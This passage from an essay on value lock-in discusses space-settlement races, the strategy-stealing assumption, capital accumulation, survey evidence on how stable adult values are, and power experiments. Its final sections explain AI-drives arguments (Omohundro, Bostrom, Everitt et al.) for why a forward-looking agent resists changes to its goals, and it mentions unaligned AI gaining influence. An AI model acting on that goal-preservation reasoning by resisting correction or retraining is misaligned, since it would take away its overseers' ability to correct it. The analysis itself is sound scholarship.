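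A small handicap matters much more if whoever arrives first takes everything. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models the settlement of space as a race of this kind. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and then launch probes towards other oases. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, since it is hard to police probes that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The number of surviving probes that each colony can expect to produce is

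G = R ÷ (C × A),

where R is what the colony can spend on probes, C is the cost of each one, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the journey.

If G were above 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could leave sooner or travel further, accept fewer survivors, and still not die out. Their descendants would become the new leading edge. This continues until the edge moves at the highest speed colonists can sustain, at which point G has usually fallen to 1. Each colony at the edge then launches a vast number of probes, of which on average only one survives to found another colony, so toughness becomes extremely valuable. If one plain probe in a trillion survives, halving the rate at which dust and breakdowns destroy probes raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand.

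In this model, the first colonists' wishes don't affect how the frontier eventually behaves. Colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others", as Hanson also argues in *The Great Filter*. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up, so few colonists remain behind the frontier and large amounts of resources there go to waste. This selection leaves hardly anyone who wants to do anything except move on.

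Hanson says his result requires that colonists differ in their values or be liable to change, that each colony be free to choose its own strategy, and that the process run for long enough. Hanson (2008) later says that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's many short journeys with a model of long-range settlement that involves few generations, so selection has far fewer chances to act. If a ruler could send probes directly to distant galaxies, all with the same instructions, most of Hanson's assumptions would fail. The ruler would need a monopoly on the first launches, and getting one depends on power rather than evolution.

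### Copying the winners

The selection argument works only if values affect how well their holders compete, and among actors who plan ahead they may not. A group that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and a group that wants to fill it with happy people both need energy, factories and weapons first, and they can acquire them in the same way.

In his 2019 post *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano begins with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control 99 per cent. He credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep about 99 per cent of the total. More generally, the strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever plan one actor uses to gain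 long-term influence, another actor with similar resources can use a matching plan to gain about as much, and can decide later what to do with it.

To copy a rival's strategy, the humans need AI systems that are as capable as the rival's and that they can trust. If the winning strategies are too complicated for people to follow, the humans must let their systems act without asking for approval at each step. A group whose AI is poorly aligned would then either fall behind or win power that serves values other than its own.

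Assadi credits Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the Forethought report, with applying this idea to space. In 2012 Shulman compared a civilisation that wants to create rich, happy lives with one that wants only to expand. He argued that the first could send out probes practically as fast as the second, and start converting star systems into happy lives once there was nowhere left to reach. A probe has to carry an AI and a huge amount of navigational data anyway, so instructions about what to do at the end might take up a billionth of its memory and slow it down by a trillionth. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact, so there would be few of the mutations that drive biological evolution.

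Whether this works depends on how small the handicap is. Suppose two civilisations start d light years apart and one is slower by a small fraction ε. If we ignore the expansion of space, the slower one arrives first only inside a sphere of radius about d/(2ε). Its home is near the edge of this sphere, which extends about d/2 towards the rival and about d/ε in the opposite direction. If they start 10 light years apart, a handicap of 1 per cent gives a radius of about 500 light years, which covers a tiny part of one galaxy. A handicap of one part in a million gives 5 million light years, which covers part of the home galaxy and most of the nearest galaxies on the side away from the rival. Shulman's one part in a trillion gives 5 trillion light years, far beyond anything reachable, so the two civilisations share the universe about equally. The slower civilisation therefore keeps a large share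 only if its handicap is below roughly one part in a billion.

Shulman's estimate easily meets this standard, but it covers only the weight of a few extra instructions. It doesn't cover stopping for a century to debate goals before launching, or refusing to use up a star system for a slightly faster launch. A hundred years' delay puts a civilisation 100 light years behind, which matters a great deal if its rival's home is only 10 light years away. A civilisation that wants to reflect first should make sure it has no nearby rivals or reach an agreement with them.

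### Saving for the long run

Copying the winners means acquiring resources first and spending them later, so it suits patient actors best. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, considers how this might affect the distribution of wealth. He observes that the distribution a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world. He thinks AI might well change this, and that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences.

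Christiano begins with a model he calls naive and empirically untenable, in which the world's existing resources produce most of its future resources. The model fits the past badly partly because human labour has produced much of the world's output. Every generation brings new workers with their own values, and an heir may spend a fortune on things its founder would have hated. If machines did the work and shared their owner's goals, capital could produce more capital without passing to anyone who disagreed with its owner.

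In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply similar reasoning to inequality. Until now capital has needed workers. When the rich save and build more machines, each machine earns less and wages rise, which limits how far wealth can concentrate. Trammell and Patel argue that this limit would disappear once AI and robots could replace workers, and that the people who saved most would then own a growing share of wealth. In their view, only a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, could reliably prevent extreme inequality.

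The earlier formula gives an idea of the speed. If capital earns 10 per cent a year, the wealth of people who reinvest 90 per cent of the income grows at 9 per cent a year, and the wealth of those who reinvest 80 per cent grows at 8 per cent. At those rates, a thrifty group that starts with 1 per cent of all wealth would hold half after about 460 years.

Selection here favours patience, which is compatible with very different goals. Someone who saves for a thousand years to build monasteries does as well as someone who saves that long to build prisons, and both do better than a ruler who spends his wealth now on palaces and parades. Competition of this kind would therefore leave room for the preferences of some powerful people but not others. It is doubtful whether today's powerful are patient enough, since few of them save most of their income for the distant future.

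One reply to Trammell and Patel is that labour will keep some of its value because customers will always want human priests and poets. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He expects AI eventually to do almost every kind of work better than people, so human labour could stay economically important only under severe restrictions on competition. A better reply is that governments could tax or seize large fortunes, as they often have. A country that did so alone might drive its capital abroad, so Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global. They also assume that human owners will keep control of machines far more capable than themselves.

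Even extreme inequality would not lock in one set of values if the owners disagreed. If a thousand very rich families each held a different creed, all of those creeds would survive. Once the economy could grow no further, each family's share of wealth would stop changing as long as property was secure.

### Values with a built-in advantage

Carlsmith separates whether human workers can compete from whether human values can. When a parent hires a guard to protect his children, the guard's work still serves the parent's values. People could likewise direct highly competitive AI systems towards human ends. But aligned AI might not be enough to save their values, and Carlsmith distinguishes two remaining problems.

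In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off. Two civilisations burn most of their stars to settle space faster, or two states spend fortunes on weapons, although all of them would prefer to hold back. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about these cases, because every party wants to stop and better technology may make promises easier to enforce. The colonists in Hanson's model might escape this way if most of them valued what they were burning.

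In the second, one side has nothing to gain from a deal. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy made it possible to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip maximiser would hate the waste and gladly sign a treaty against it, but the locusts would refuse because they like burning galaxies. Their rivals can't simply copy them, since a rival that burned every galaxy would have nothing left to enjoy.

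Shulman's reply partly covers this case. A civilisation that wanted happy lives would also burn resources for speed, as long as it gained more than it used, and would stop when few new galaxies remained within reach. Its losses to the locusts depend on how much speed it could gain by burning the resources of the last galaxies. If probes can get close to the maximum speed with few resources, burning more makes almost no difference and the locusts have no real advantage. If burning each extra galaxy adds another 1 per cent to the speed, then by the earlier geometry the locusts get nearly everything that their rivals are unwilling to burn resources to reach. Nobody knows enough about the engineering to say which case is closer to the truth.

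It also matters whether space, once settled, is easy to defend. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80 per cent, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about warfare in space.

He admits that the locusts are "a little cheat-sy", because he has chosen the one kind of rival that cannot be bargained with. Nobody seems to have such values now, but he thinks the danger develops gradually. People and organisations that begin to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that value it only as a means, and competition may then push values further towards power. This could happen among a ruler's own followers. A ruler who promotes the officials who bring him the most territory may end up surrounded by people who care only about gaining more.

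Carlsmith lists several less exotic disadvantages:

- Some people won't lie, steal or kill to get ahead.
- The most effective methods may involve suffering or tyranny, which some actors want to avoid for its own sake.
- Anyone who cares about biological humans has something fragile to protect.
- It may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others.
- A reckless actor may beat a reflective one, even if recklessness is a mistake by its own standards.

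Most of these would usually handicap a decent ruler more than a ruthless one. But a racist dictator also has a fragile population to protect, and a religious one may be bound by rules that an atheist could ignore.

Another item on Carlsmith's list bears directly on lock-in. Some actors don't much mind if their successors want something different, so they save the resources that others devote to preventing it. Suppose two companies can each build a new generation of AI managers that is much more capable but harder to check. One waits five years for proof that the new managers share its goals, while the other goes ahead at once. If such choices keep coming up, actors that tolerate change in their successors will gain a disproportionate share of influence over the future, and competition will never entirely stop affecting which values prevail.

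This pressure has a limit. An actor that doesn't care what its successors want may have many of them, but they will spread a mix of values rather than its own. Some countries lost control of their colonies but still had a lasting influence through the language and laws the colonists kept. So selection may favour intermediate stability, in which descendants resemble their ancestors without being copies. A ruler who wanted successors to keep exactly the same values forever would then be at a disadvantage, but one who would accept a rough similarity might not be.

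This disadvantage depends on how much checking slows growth. By the earlier estimate, a ruler who started with 99 per cent of the economy would keep more than nine-tenths of it if checking reduced his growth rate by 2 per cent. If checking reduced his growth rate by a fifth, he would lose almost everything long before growth ended. Checking is likely to slow growth most while new kinds of minds keep appearing and least once technology has stopped changing, so the first few generations of advanced AI may be the hardest time to hold on to one's values while competing.

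Competition may not have a single winner. Carlsmith remarks that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. If no single set of values is the most competitive, selection alone won't determine the outcome, and the starting point may still matter a great deal.

### Ways out of competition

In principle, people could prevent selection by ensuring that nobody with highly competitive values ever exists. Bostrom thinks this is hopeless as a main strategy, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. He prefers to change what competition rewards. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that still enjoy things, so that those minds did best in at least some niche.

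Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market alone would not protect such minds. More efficient rivals might steal from them or buy political influence. The minds' own values might change over time. And if a million people all want such minds to exist in the distant future, each may leave the expense to the others. If only one country introduced the tax, it would be at a disadvantage against the rest, and selection would continue between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

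Assadi allows for more possibilities. He identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle let people escape an evolutionary future:

1. A world government bans practices that bring a competitive advantage but have consequences nobody wants.
2. Strong multilateral coordination lets independent powers agree to hold back and keep to the agreement.
3. A strong defensive advantage lets each power ignore its competitors and live as it likes.

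His example for the second condition is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who began to manage their own fishing grounds in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. The fishers watched one another, so they needed no outside authority. Great powers have a harder problem, because a state that makes a concession may face a stronger opponent afterwards. If two countries agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory accordingly instead of fighting. But nothing stops the favoured country from then using its new territory to demand more.

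Technology might help if rivals jointly built robots to enforce a treaty, or if advanced AI systems could show one another their code to prove that they will keep their promises. Assadi is cautious about both ideas. He cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for checking that a dismantled weapon was a real nuclear warhead. The software had to produce false results without expert judges spotting the deception in its code, and the winning program passed objects containing very little fissile material. If future AI systems resemble scaled-up versions of today's, they may also understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

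To combine the conditions, Assadi multiplies the probabilities that each of them fails:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi offers no estimates of his own. Someone who thought the three probabilities were 60, 70 and 50 per cent would have to give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 21 per cent. If the three were equal, each would have to be below about 22 per cent to bring this minimum under 1 per cent. He argues that only someone very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold can dismiss an evolutionary future. The minimum probability should be lower if extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI might come first.

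The figure is a lower bound because each escape might exist and still fail. A world government could hold power for a million years and then break up, leaving most of the future to competition between its successors. But the bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. The strategy-stealing assumption gives a reason to doubt this, because if every kind of value competes equally well, unrestrained competition doesn't favour any of them. Assadi treats Shulman's argument as a form of the third condition, since a civilisation that competes now and enjoys itself later needs to be safe by the time it stops competing. He adds that its members must also be willing to give up present consumption for benefits in the far future.

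Restraining competition has its own risks. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint, at least against locusts, and he finds this frightening. Whoever prevents dangerous rivals from growing up is like Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. The same power could produce stagnation or tyranny. Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A world government strong enough to keep selection from determining the future would therefore also make it much easier for a few people to impose their preferences on everyone else.

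## Do people's values stay the same over a long life and in power?

Even a ruler without rivals will shape the distant future as he now prefers only if his preferences stay the same. Most of the evidence on whether human rulers' preferences last comes from studies of people who are not rulers. Researchers have asked thousands of ordinary adults the same questions over years or decades, and psychologists have given volunteers small amounts of power in laboratories. No comparable series of measurements exists for heads of state.

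### Do adults change their minds for good?

People who answer the same survey question twice often give different answers, which could mean that they have changed their minds or only that they were in a different mood. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of what is going on. In the active updating model, a person's answer at interview t is

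y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t),

where v(t) is the effect of whatever has happened since the previous interview. Each experience moves people to a new position, and they stay there until something else moves them. In the settled dispositions model, the answer is

y(t) = U + v(t),

where U is a tendency that the person formed before the survey began and v(t) is a passing influence or a slip. A man might express less trust in strangers just after a burglary, but two years later he will be back near U.

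Three interviews are enough to distinguish the two models. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because it reflects more of what has happened to them. If their dispositions are settled, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. The sociologists calculated the second answer's share of the predictive weight, which is 0.5 for a fully settled disposition and approaches 1 for pure updating. They did this for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the US General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of adults three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

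For most questions the share was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 of them there was no evidence of updating. One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer at the third interview. But 147 did, so perhaps 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, had changed their minds for good. Lasting change did not exceed 5 per cent on any question.

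People were more likely to make lasting changes when their circumstances reinforced them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun usually still owns it two years later. Many people also changed their minds about gay rights, which were intensely debated in public at the time. Age made a consistent difference on only 22 questions, and on 14 of these the young changed more. People over 30 showed no detectable lasting change in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves.

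In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the test with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They analysed each question separately in each group of respondents, giving 536 datasets. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71 per cent of these and the active-updating model in 16 per cent. They used the same interviews as the earlier test, so this result is a check on the statistics.

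Both tests cover only four years. The 2020 method also ignores any shift shared equally by the whole population, and mistakes in answering make people look more settled than they are. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used longer surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits, and found that people keep changing in lasting ways. But the changes were small. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that people in these surveys moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, where one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person and the average.

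Edelmann and colleagues think the dispute should have been about how much adults change, not whether they do, since some always do. They collected 609 questions from seven long-running surveys, set aside random fluctuation, and calculated what share of the remaining variation came from people changing during the survey rather than from differences they already had when it began. That share was about 9 per cent for the median question and 26 per cent for the most changeable. It usually rose when they followed the same question for longer. People whose values look stable over a decade could therefore still change a good deal over a lifetime, and perhaps more if they lived longer.

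### Rank and level

The preferences that matter for lock-in are those people hold for their own sake, whereas opinions about abortion or government spending may be means to something else. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values comes closer to such preferences. It includes power, achievement, security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction (the wish to think and act for oneself). Some of these values conflict, so someone who gives great weight to power usually gives less to the welfare of others.

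A person's values can stay the same in rank or in level. Someone who cares more about security than most of their peers at 30 keeps that rank if they still do at 60, and keeps the same level if they care about it exactly as much as before. If everyone came to care more about security by the same amount, everyone's level would change but the ranking would not. If half the population came to care more and the other half less by the same amount, the average would stay the same, but people's ranks could change.

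Lock-in depends on how strongly a ruler holds his values, not on how he ranks against other people. A dictator may still be the most ambitious man in the country, but if he and everyone else have become much less ambitious, he may no longer want what he wanted when he seized power.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys over 12 years. It measured whether people kept their rank relative to each other on each value, using a correlation that would be 1 if everybody stayed in the same order and 0 if the old order did not help predict the new one. The average over nine values was 0.44. Answers given only one to three years apart correlated at just 0.53, so much of the instability was probably noise in the answers. The least stable value was power, at 0.38.

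The average importance people gave to different values changed mainly in the youngest generation, who came to care more about security and self-direction and less about power and excitement. The oldest generation's averages hardly changed, but its members' rankings relative to one another were less stable than those of the baby boomers, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.47. A steady average can therefore hide people changing in opposite directions.

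Results from Germany suggest that values take longer to settle than the American surveys imply. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers over 18 years and a representative sample of 19,566 people over 26 years. All the values they examined kept changing up to age 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. The activists were unusual, and the national survey asked about life goals such as having children or a career, which match Schwartz's values only loosely. Neither group was much over 50 at the end, so we can learn little about old age from these results.

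The average dictator is now about 65, so most are well past the years when people change fastest. But some of the longest-lasting dictators took power much younger, such as Fidel Castro at 32 and Muammar Gaddafi at 27.

### Do people expect to change?

People may be poor judges of how stable their own values are. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. Participants of all ages remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. For example, 30-year-olds remembered changing more in their twenties than 20-year-olds expected to. Participants would also pay an average of $129 to see their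 current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago.

Critics have objected that Quoidbach and his colleagues compared some people's predictions with other people's memories, and that memory may exaggerate past change. The researchers had partly anticipated this by using another survey, which tested the same people's personalities twice, about a decade apart. The measured change was close to what their own participants remembered. But that survey covered personality, not values, and the difference between two tests includes errors in answering, which inflate apparent change. Predicting no change is also not always a mistake. Someone who expects her taste in music to change but doesn't know how can do no better than to name her present favourite.

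People probably underestimate how much they will change, though by how much is uncertain. A ruler who made this mistake would take fewer precautions against changing.

### How societies change when individuals do not

In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adults rarely change their minds for good, much of this kind of shift must come from cohort replacement, in which old people die and younger people with different views take their place. Kiley and Vaisey found that both cohort replacement and individual changes of mind have shifted opinion in recent years. Many people changed their minds about gay marriage, but support for legal marijuana grew mainly through cohort replacement.

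The longer people live, the slower this process is. Suppose people live for 60 years after reaching adulthood, the population is constant, and 20 per cent of those who die but 80 per cent of new adults hold a particular view. One adult in 60 is replaced each year, so support for the view rises by one percentage point a year. If adult life lasted 600 years, support would rise by one point a decade. If nobody died and there was no room for children, it would rise only if somebody changed their mind.

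The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and their successors grow up with it. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, suggests that moral progress may work the same way and may require new people whose elders have not chosen their beliefs. People who could choose their descendants' values might end this kind of progress even if they still died.

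Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 small research areas in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar areas whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison areas, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9 per cent. The increase in papers by outsiders kept growing, and within five years it had made up for the loss. These additional papers drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large proportion became highly cited.

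The newcomers were mostly people from other fields, not the dead scientist's established rivals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in her own field. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away.

This supports only part of Planck's claim. The new results show that a famous person can hold back a field simply by being in it. They don't show that the stars were stubborn, and earlier tests had found little evidence that older scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. A ruler who never died might hold back politics in a similar way, and the effect would probably be stronger because rulers, unlike scientists, can imprison people who disagree with them.

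### What would much longer lives do to values?

Leijen and colleagues report that Schwartz named three possible sources of value change in adults: events such as wars and economic crises, the physical decline of old age, and turning points such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. A ruler who never aged would escape physical decline and never retire, and after a few centuries he would have been through most other turning points many times. But he would live through far more wars and crises than anyone has yet.

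It also matters why adults change so little. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that the situations that produce lasting change may become rare in adult life, or that people may become less able or willing to respond to them. If adults are stable because their surroundings are, a ruler's values could change quickly when a new technology transformed the world around him. If they are stable because an ageing brain becomes less flexible, a treatment that rejuvenated the brain might make them as changeable as they were when young. And if experience itself makes people rigid, someone who lived to 500 might become more rigid than anyone before them.

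Small chances of changing one's mind also add up over a long life. Suppose a ruler has a 1 per cent chance every two years of permanently changing his mind on some issue, which is slightly higher than the rate for most questions in the General Social Survey. If that chance stays the same, he has a 61 per cent chance of keeping his view for a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping it for a thousand years.

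The chance may not stay the same, however, and successive changes might cancel out or accumulate. Lersch's figure of 0.07 standard deviations in a decade is compatible with at least three very different futures:

- If people keep moving in one direction at this rate, they will move by one standard deviation in about 140 years and by seven in a thousand.
- If each decade's movement has a random direction, the distance grows with the square root of time. The typical movement is about 0.7 standard deviations after a thousand years, and it takes 100,000 years to reach seven.
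- If something keeps drawing people back towards a settled disposition, they may never move much further than they do in the first few decades.

Surveys spanning a few decades can hardly distinguish these possibilities, and few such surveys exist. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier research projects that took a true lifespan approach to adult values, the Dutch and German ones above. Using the 26 years of German data to forecast a million years of one ruler's values would be like using 18 hours of a person's life to forecast the other 80 years.

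### Does power change people?

Powerful people might have unusual values because power has changed them, or because people with unusual values are more likely to seek power and get it. Experiments can separate these explanations by giving power to people at random.

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some volunteers to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their forehead. A third of those who had written about having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power makes people worse at taking other people's perspectives.

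In another experiment from the same paper, volunteers read a friendly-sounding message along with background information suggesting it was sarcastic. Those who had written about having power were more likely to assume that the recipient, who lacked this information, would detect the sarcasm. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 3* (2016) with more than 3,000 participants, mostly students at 20 universities, and found practically no effect. Their result is a good reason not to rely on small studies of this type, though it does not refute the experiment with the letter E. Both experiments also had volunteers write about power for a few minutes, which is a poor substitute for having it.

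Samuel Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power over money in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could raise their own pay by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders chose such options more often if they had more followers or a wider range of choices. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty beforehand were less corrupt at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

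The experimenters assigned the power, so selection cannot explain why leaders with more of it behaved worse. But their values may not have changed. A leader with more options has more opportunities to enrich himself, so someone who was always somewhat greedy will take more. The decline of the honest leaders looks more like a change of values, though they may only have learned that nobody would punish them.

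An older experiment suggests that power can free people to act on the dispositions they already have, good or bad. In *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power*, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) seated students in either a professor's chair or the visitor's chair and let them divide a set of tedious tasks with somebody else. Students who usually attended to other people's needs took on more of the work if they sat in the professor's chair, while those who usually kept track of what others owed them took on less. The samples were small, and the cue was as slight as many whose effects later failed to replicate.

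One way to tell whether power changes people's values or only frees them to act on the values they already had would be to take the power away again. Someone whose values had changed should keep behaving differently, while someone who had only been freed should return to his former behaviour. Nobody can safely run this test on a dictator, but the answer matters for lock-in. If power changes people, the values that last may not be the ones the dictator held when he won power. If power only frees them, his values may have been stable all along, but supporters who judged him by his conduct when he still needed them may have badly misjudged what they were helping to make permanent.

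### Are the powerful different to begin with?

Future elites seem to differ from other people before they hold office. In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman and colleagues studied students at Yale Law School, which has produced many American politicians and judges. Each student repeatedly divided money with an anonymous person, and each dollar the student gave up might deliver 50 cents or two dollars. This design separates how selfish students are from how they trade off equality against the total payout. Someone who wants equal shares gives up more when each dollar delivers less, whereas someone who wants the largest total gives up more when each dollar delivers more.

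The law students were more selfish than a broad sample of Americans and put much more weight on the total relative to equality. Students who cared more about equality were more likely to later work for non-profit organisations. The students had not yet held high office, so it cannot have caused these differences, but wealthy families or legal training might have.

These results may not apply to rulers. The surveys describe typical people, and someone who spends 20 years fighting his way to absolute power is not typical. The Yale students may also differ from rulers, since most of them will become lawyers. The laboratory volunteers had power over small sums of money for about an hour and knew that researchers were watching, whereas a dictator can have power for decades over people who are afraid to contradict him.

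Some of the evidence suggests that rulers' values would be more stable than ordinary people's. Edelmann and colleagues found that college graduates changed less than people without degrees on more than 80 per cent of the General Social Survey's questions, and many rulers are well educated. Rulers can also arrange their surroundings to support what they already believe. But they have experiences that few survey respondents have had, such as ordering a massacre, and these may change their values. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in the third century BC and then, according to his own inscriptions, felt such remorse at the slaughter that he gave up wars of conquest. He may have exaggerated his conversion, and he kept the conquered territory.

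A ruler who takes power in middle age will probably keep most of his broad values for the rest of a normal lifespan. The evidence is much weaker on whether gaining power would itself change those values, and there is almost none on what would happen to them over centuries.

### Is drift normal?

In a 2018 blog post, *On Value Drift*, Hanson observes that values have changed throughout history and have tended to move further from those of any given era as time passes. To him this looks like a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far it can go. People's values change during their lives, cultures change together, competition favours some values over others, and luck changes who has influence. Hanson expects most of these processes to speed up when society changes faster. Farming and industry each brought a large jump in the rate of change, and another jump could make values drift much faster.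 People who live longer will also see more of the drift.

Hanson thinks that someone who fears a future run by AI because its values would drift away from ours should be nearly as worried about a future run by our human descendants, whose values would drift too. This point is useful because people often compare AI with an imaginary humanity whose values never change.

But Hanson describes changes in whole populations, and the surveys suggest that much of this kind of change comes from new people replacing old ones. A single ruler who never died and never shared power would avoid generational replacement, shifts of influence and, if he had no rivals, competition. His values could then change only through changes in his own mind, which the surveys show are slow. But if his values drifted at random, even slowly, there would be no limit to how far they could eventually move, and no one has lived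 long enough to show whether they would drift this way.

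## Would the powerful want their preferences to stay fixed?

With good enough technology, a ruler might be able to stop his values from drifting. Whether he would do so depends on what he wants. The usual argument that he would comes from AI research, but it should apply to any agent that has goals and can look ahead.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent destroys books instead of collecting them, which is a terrible outcome by its original goals. An agent that foresaw this change would therefore go to great lengths to prevent it.

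Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general version of this idea "goal-content integrity". The argument has three steps:

1. An agent chooses between its options by how well they serve the goals it has now.
2. If its goals change, its future self will pursue the new goals and will usually serve the present ones worse.
3. The agent therefore has a reason now to prevent the change.

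The agent protects its goals only as a means of achieving them. The argument covers only final goals, so a ruler who wants churches can still switch from stone to concrete. Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software agents, because an agent that can copy itself exactly need not mind losing one copy if others with the same goals survive.

The reason to keep a preference fixed is stronger when more of its goal lies in the future. For example, a man who wants only to see his rival hanged has no reason to keep that desire once the rival is dead.

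### Three ways of judging the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and found that it depends on how the agent judges the future. In their model, the agent has a utility function, which gives every course of events a score between 0 and 1. At each step t it chooses an action and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value of a choice, which in slightly simplified notation are:

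- Hedonistic: E_same[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k) ]
- Ignorant: E_same[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]
- Realistic: E_true[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ]

The sum runs over every step k from t onwards, h_k is everything that has happened up to step k, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The agent's current utility function is u_t, and u_(k+1) is the one it will have by the end of step k. E_same is an average over possible futures in which the agent keeps following its present plan even if it changes its goals. E_true allows for the agent behaving differently once its goals change.

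A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goals it will have at that moment. Ignorant and realistic agents both judge the future by their present goals, but only the realistic agent foresees how new goals would change its behaviour.

Suppose a ruler cares only about churches and scores each decade by the fraction of ten planned churches that he completes. With his present goal he completes eight. A drug would make him perfectly content with anything, and he would then build none. The three formulas give these scores for the next decade:

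| Way of judging | Keep the goal | Take the drug | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Takes the drug |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0 | Refuses the drug |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the top score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage its goals by accident. A realistic agent that starts with the best possible plan never modifies itself in a way that makes it worse at serving its original goals, though it may still rewrite its code to run faster.

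The theorem describes a perfect planner who knows the consequences of every change he could make to himself. No human ruler is like that, and not everyone judges the future as the realistic agent does. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised his students to wish for events to happen as they do, rather than ask that events happen as they wish, which is close to the hedonistic agent's solution. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius admired Epictetus and worked hard to change his own desires, but he also tried to control events, spending years at war on the Danube.

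### When a change of goals pays

The proof assumes that an agent's goals affect the world only through its actions. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption, but it is false if other people can detect an agent's goals, and several of the known exceptions to goal preservation arise for that reason.

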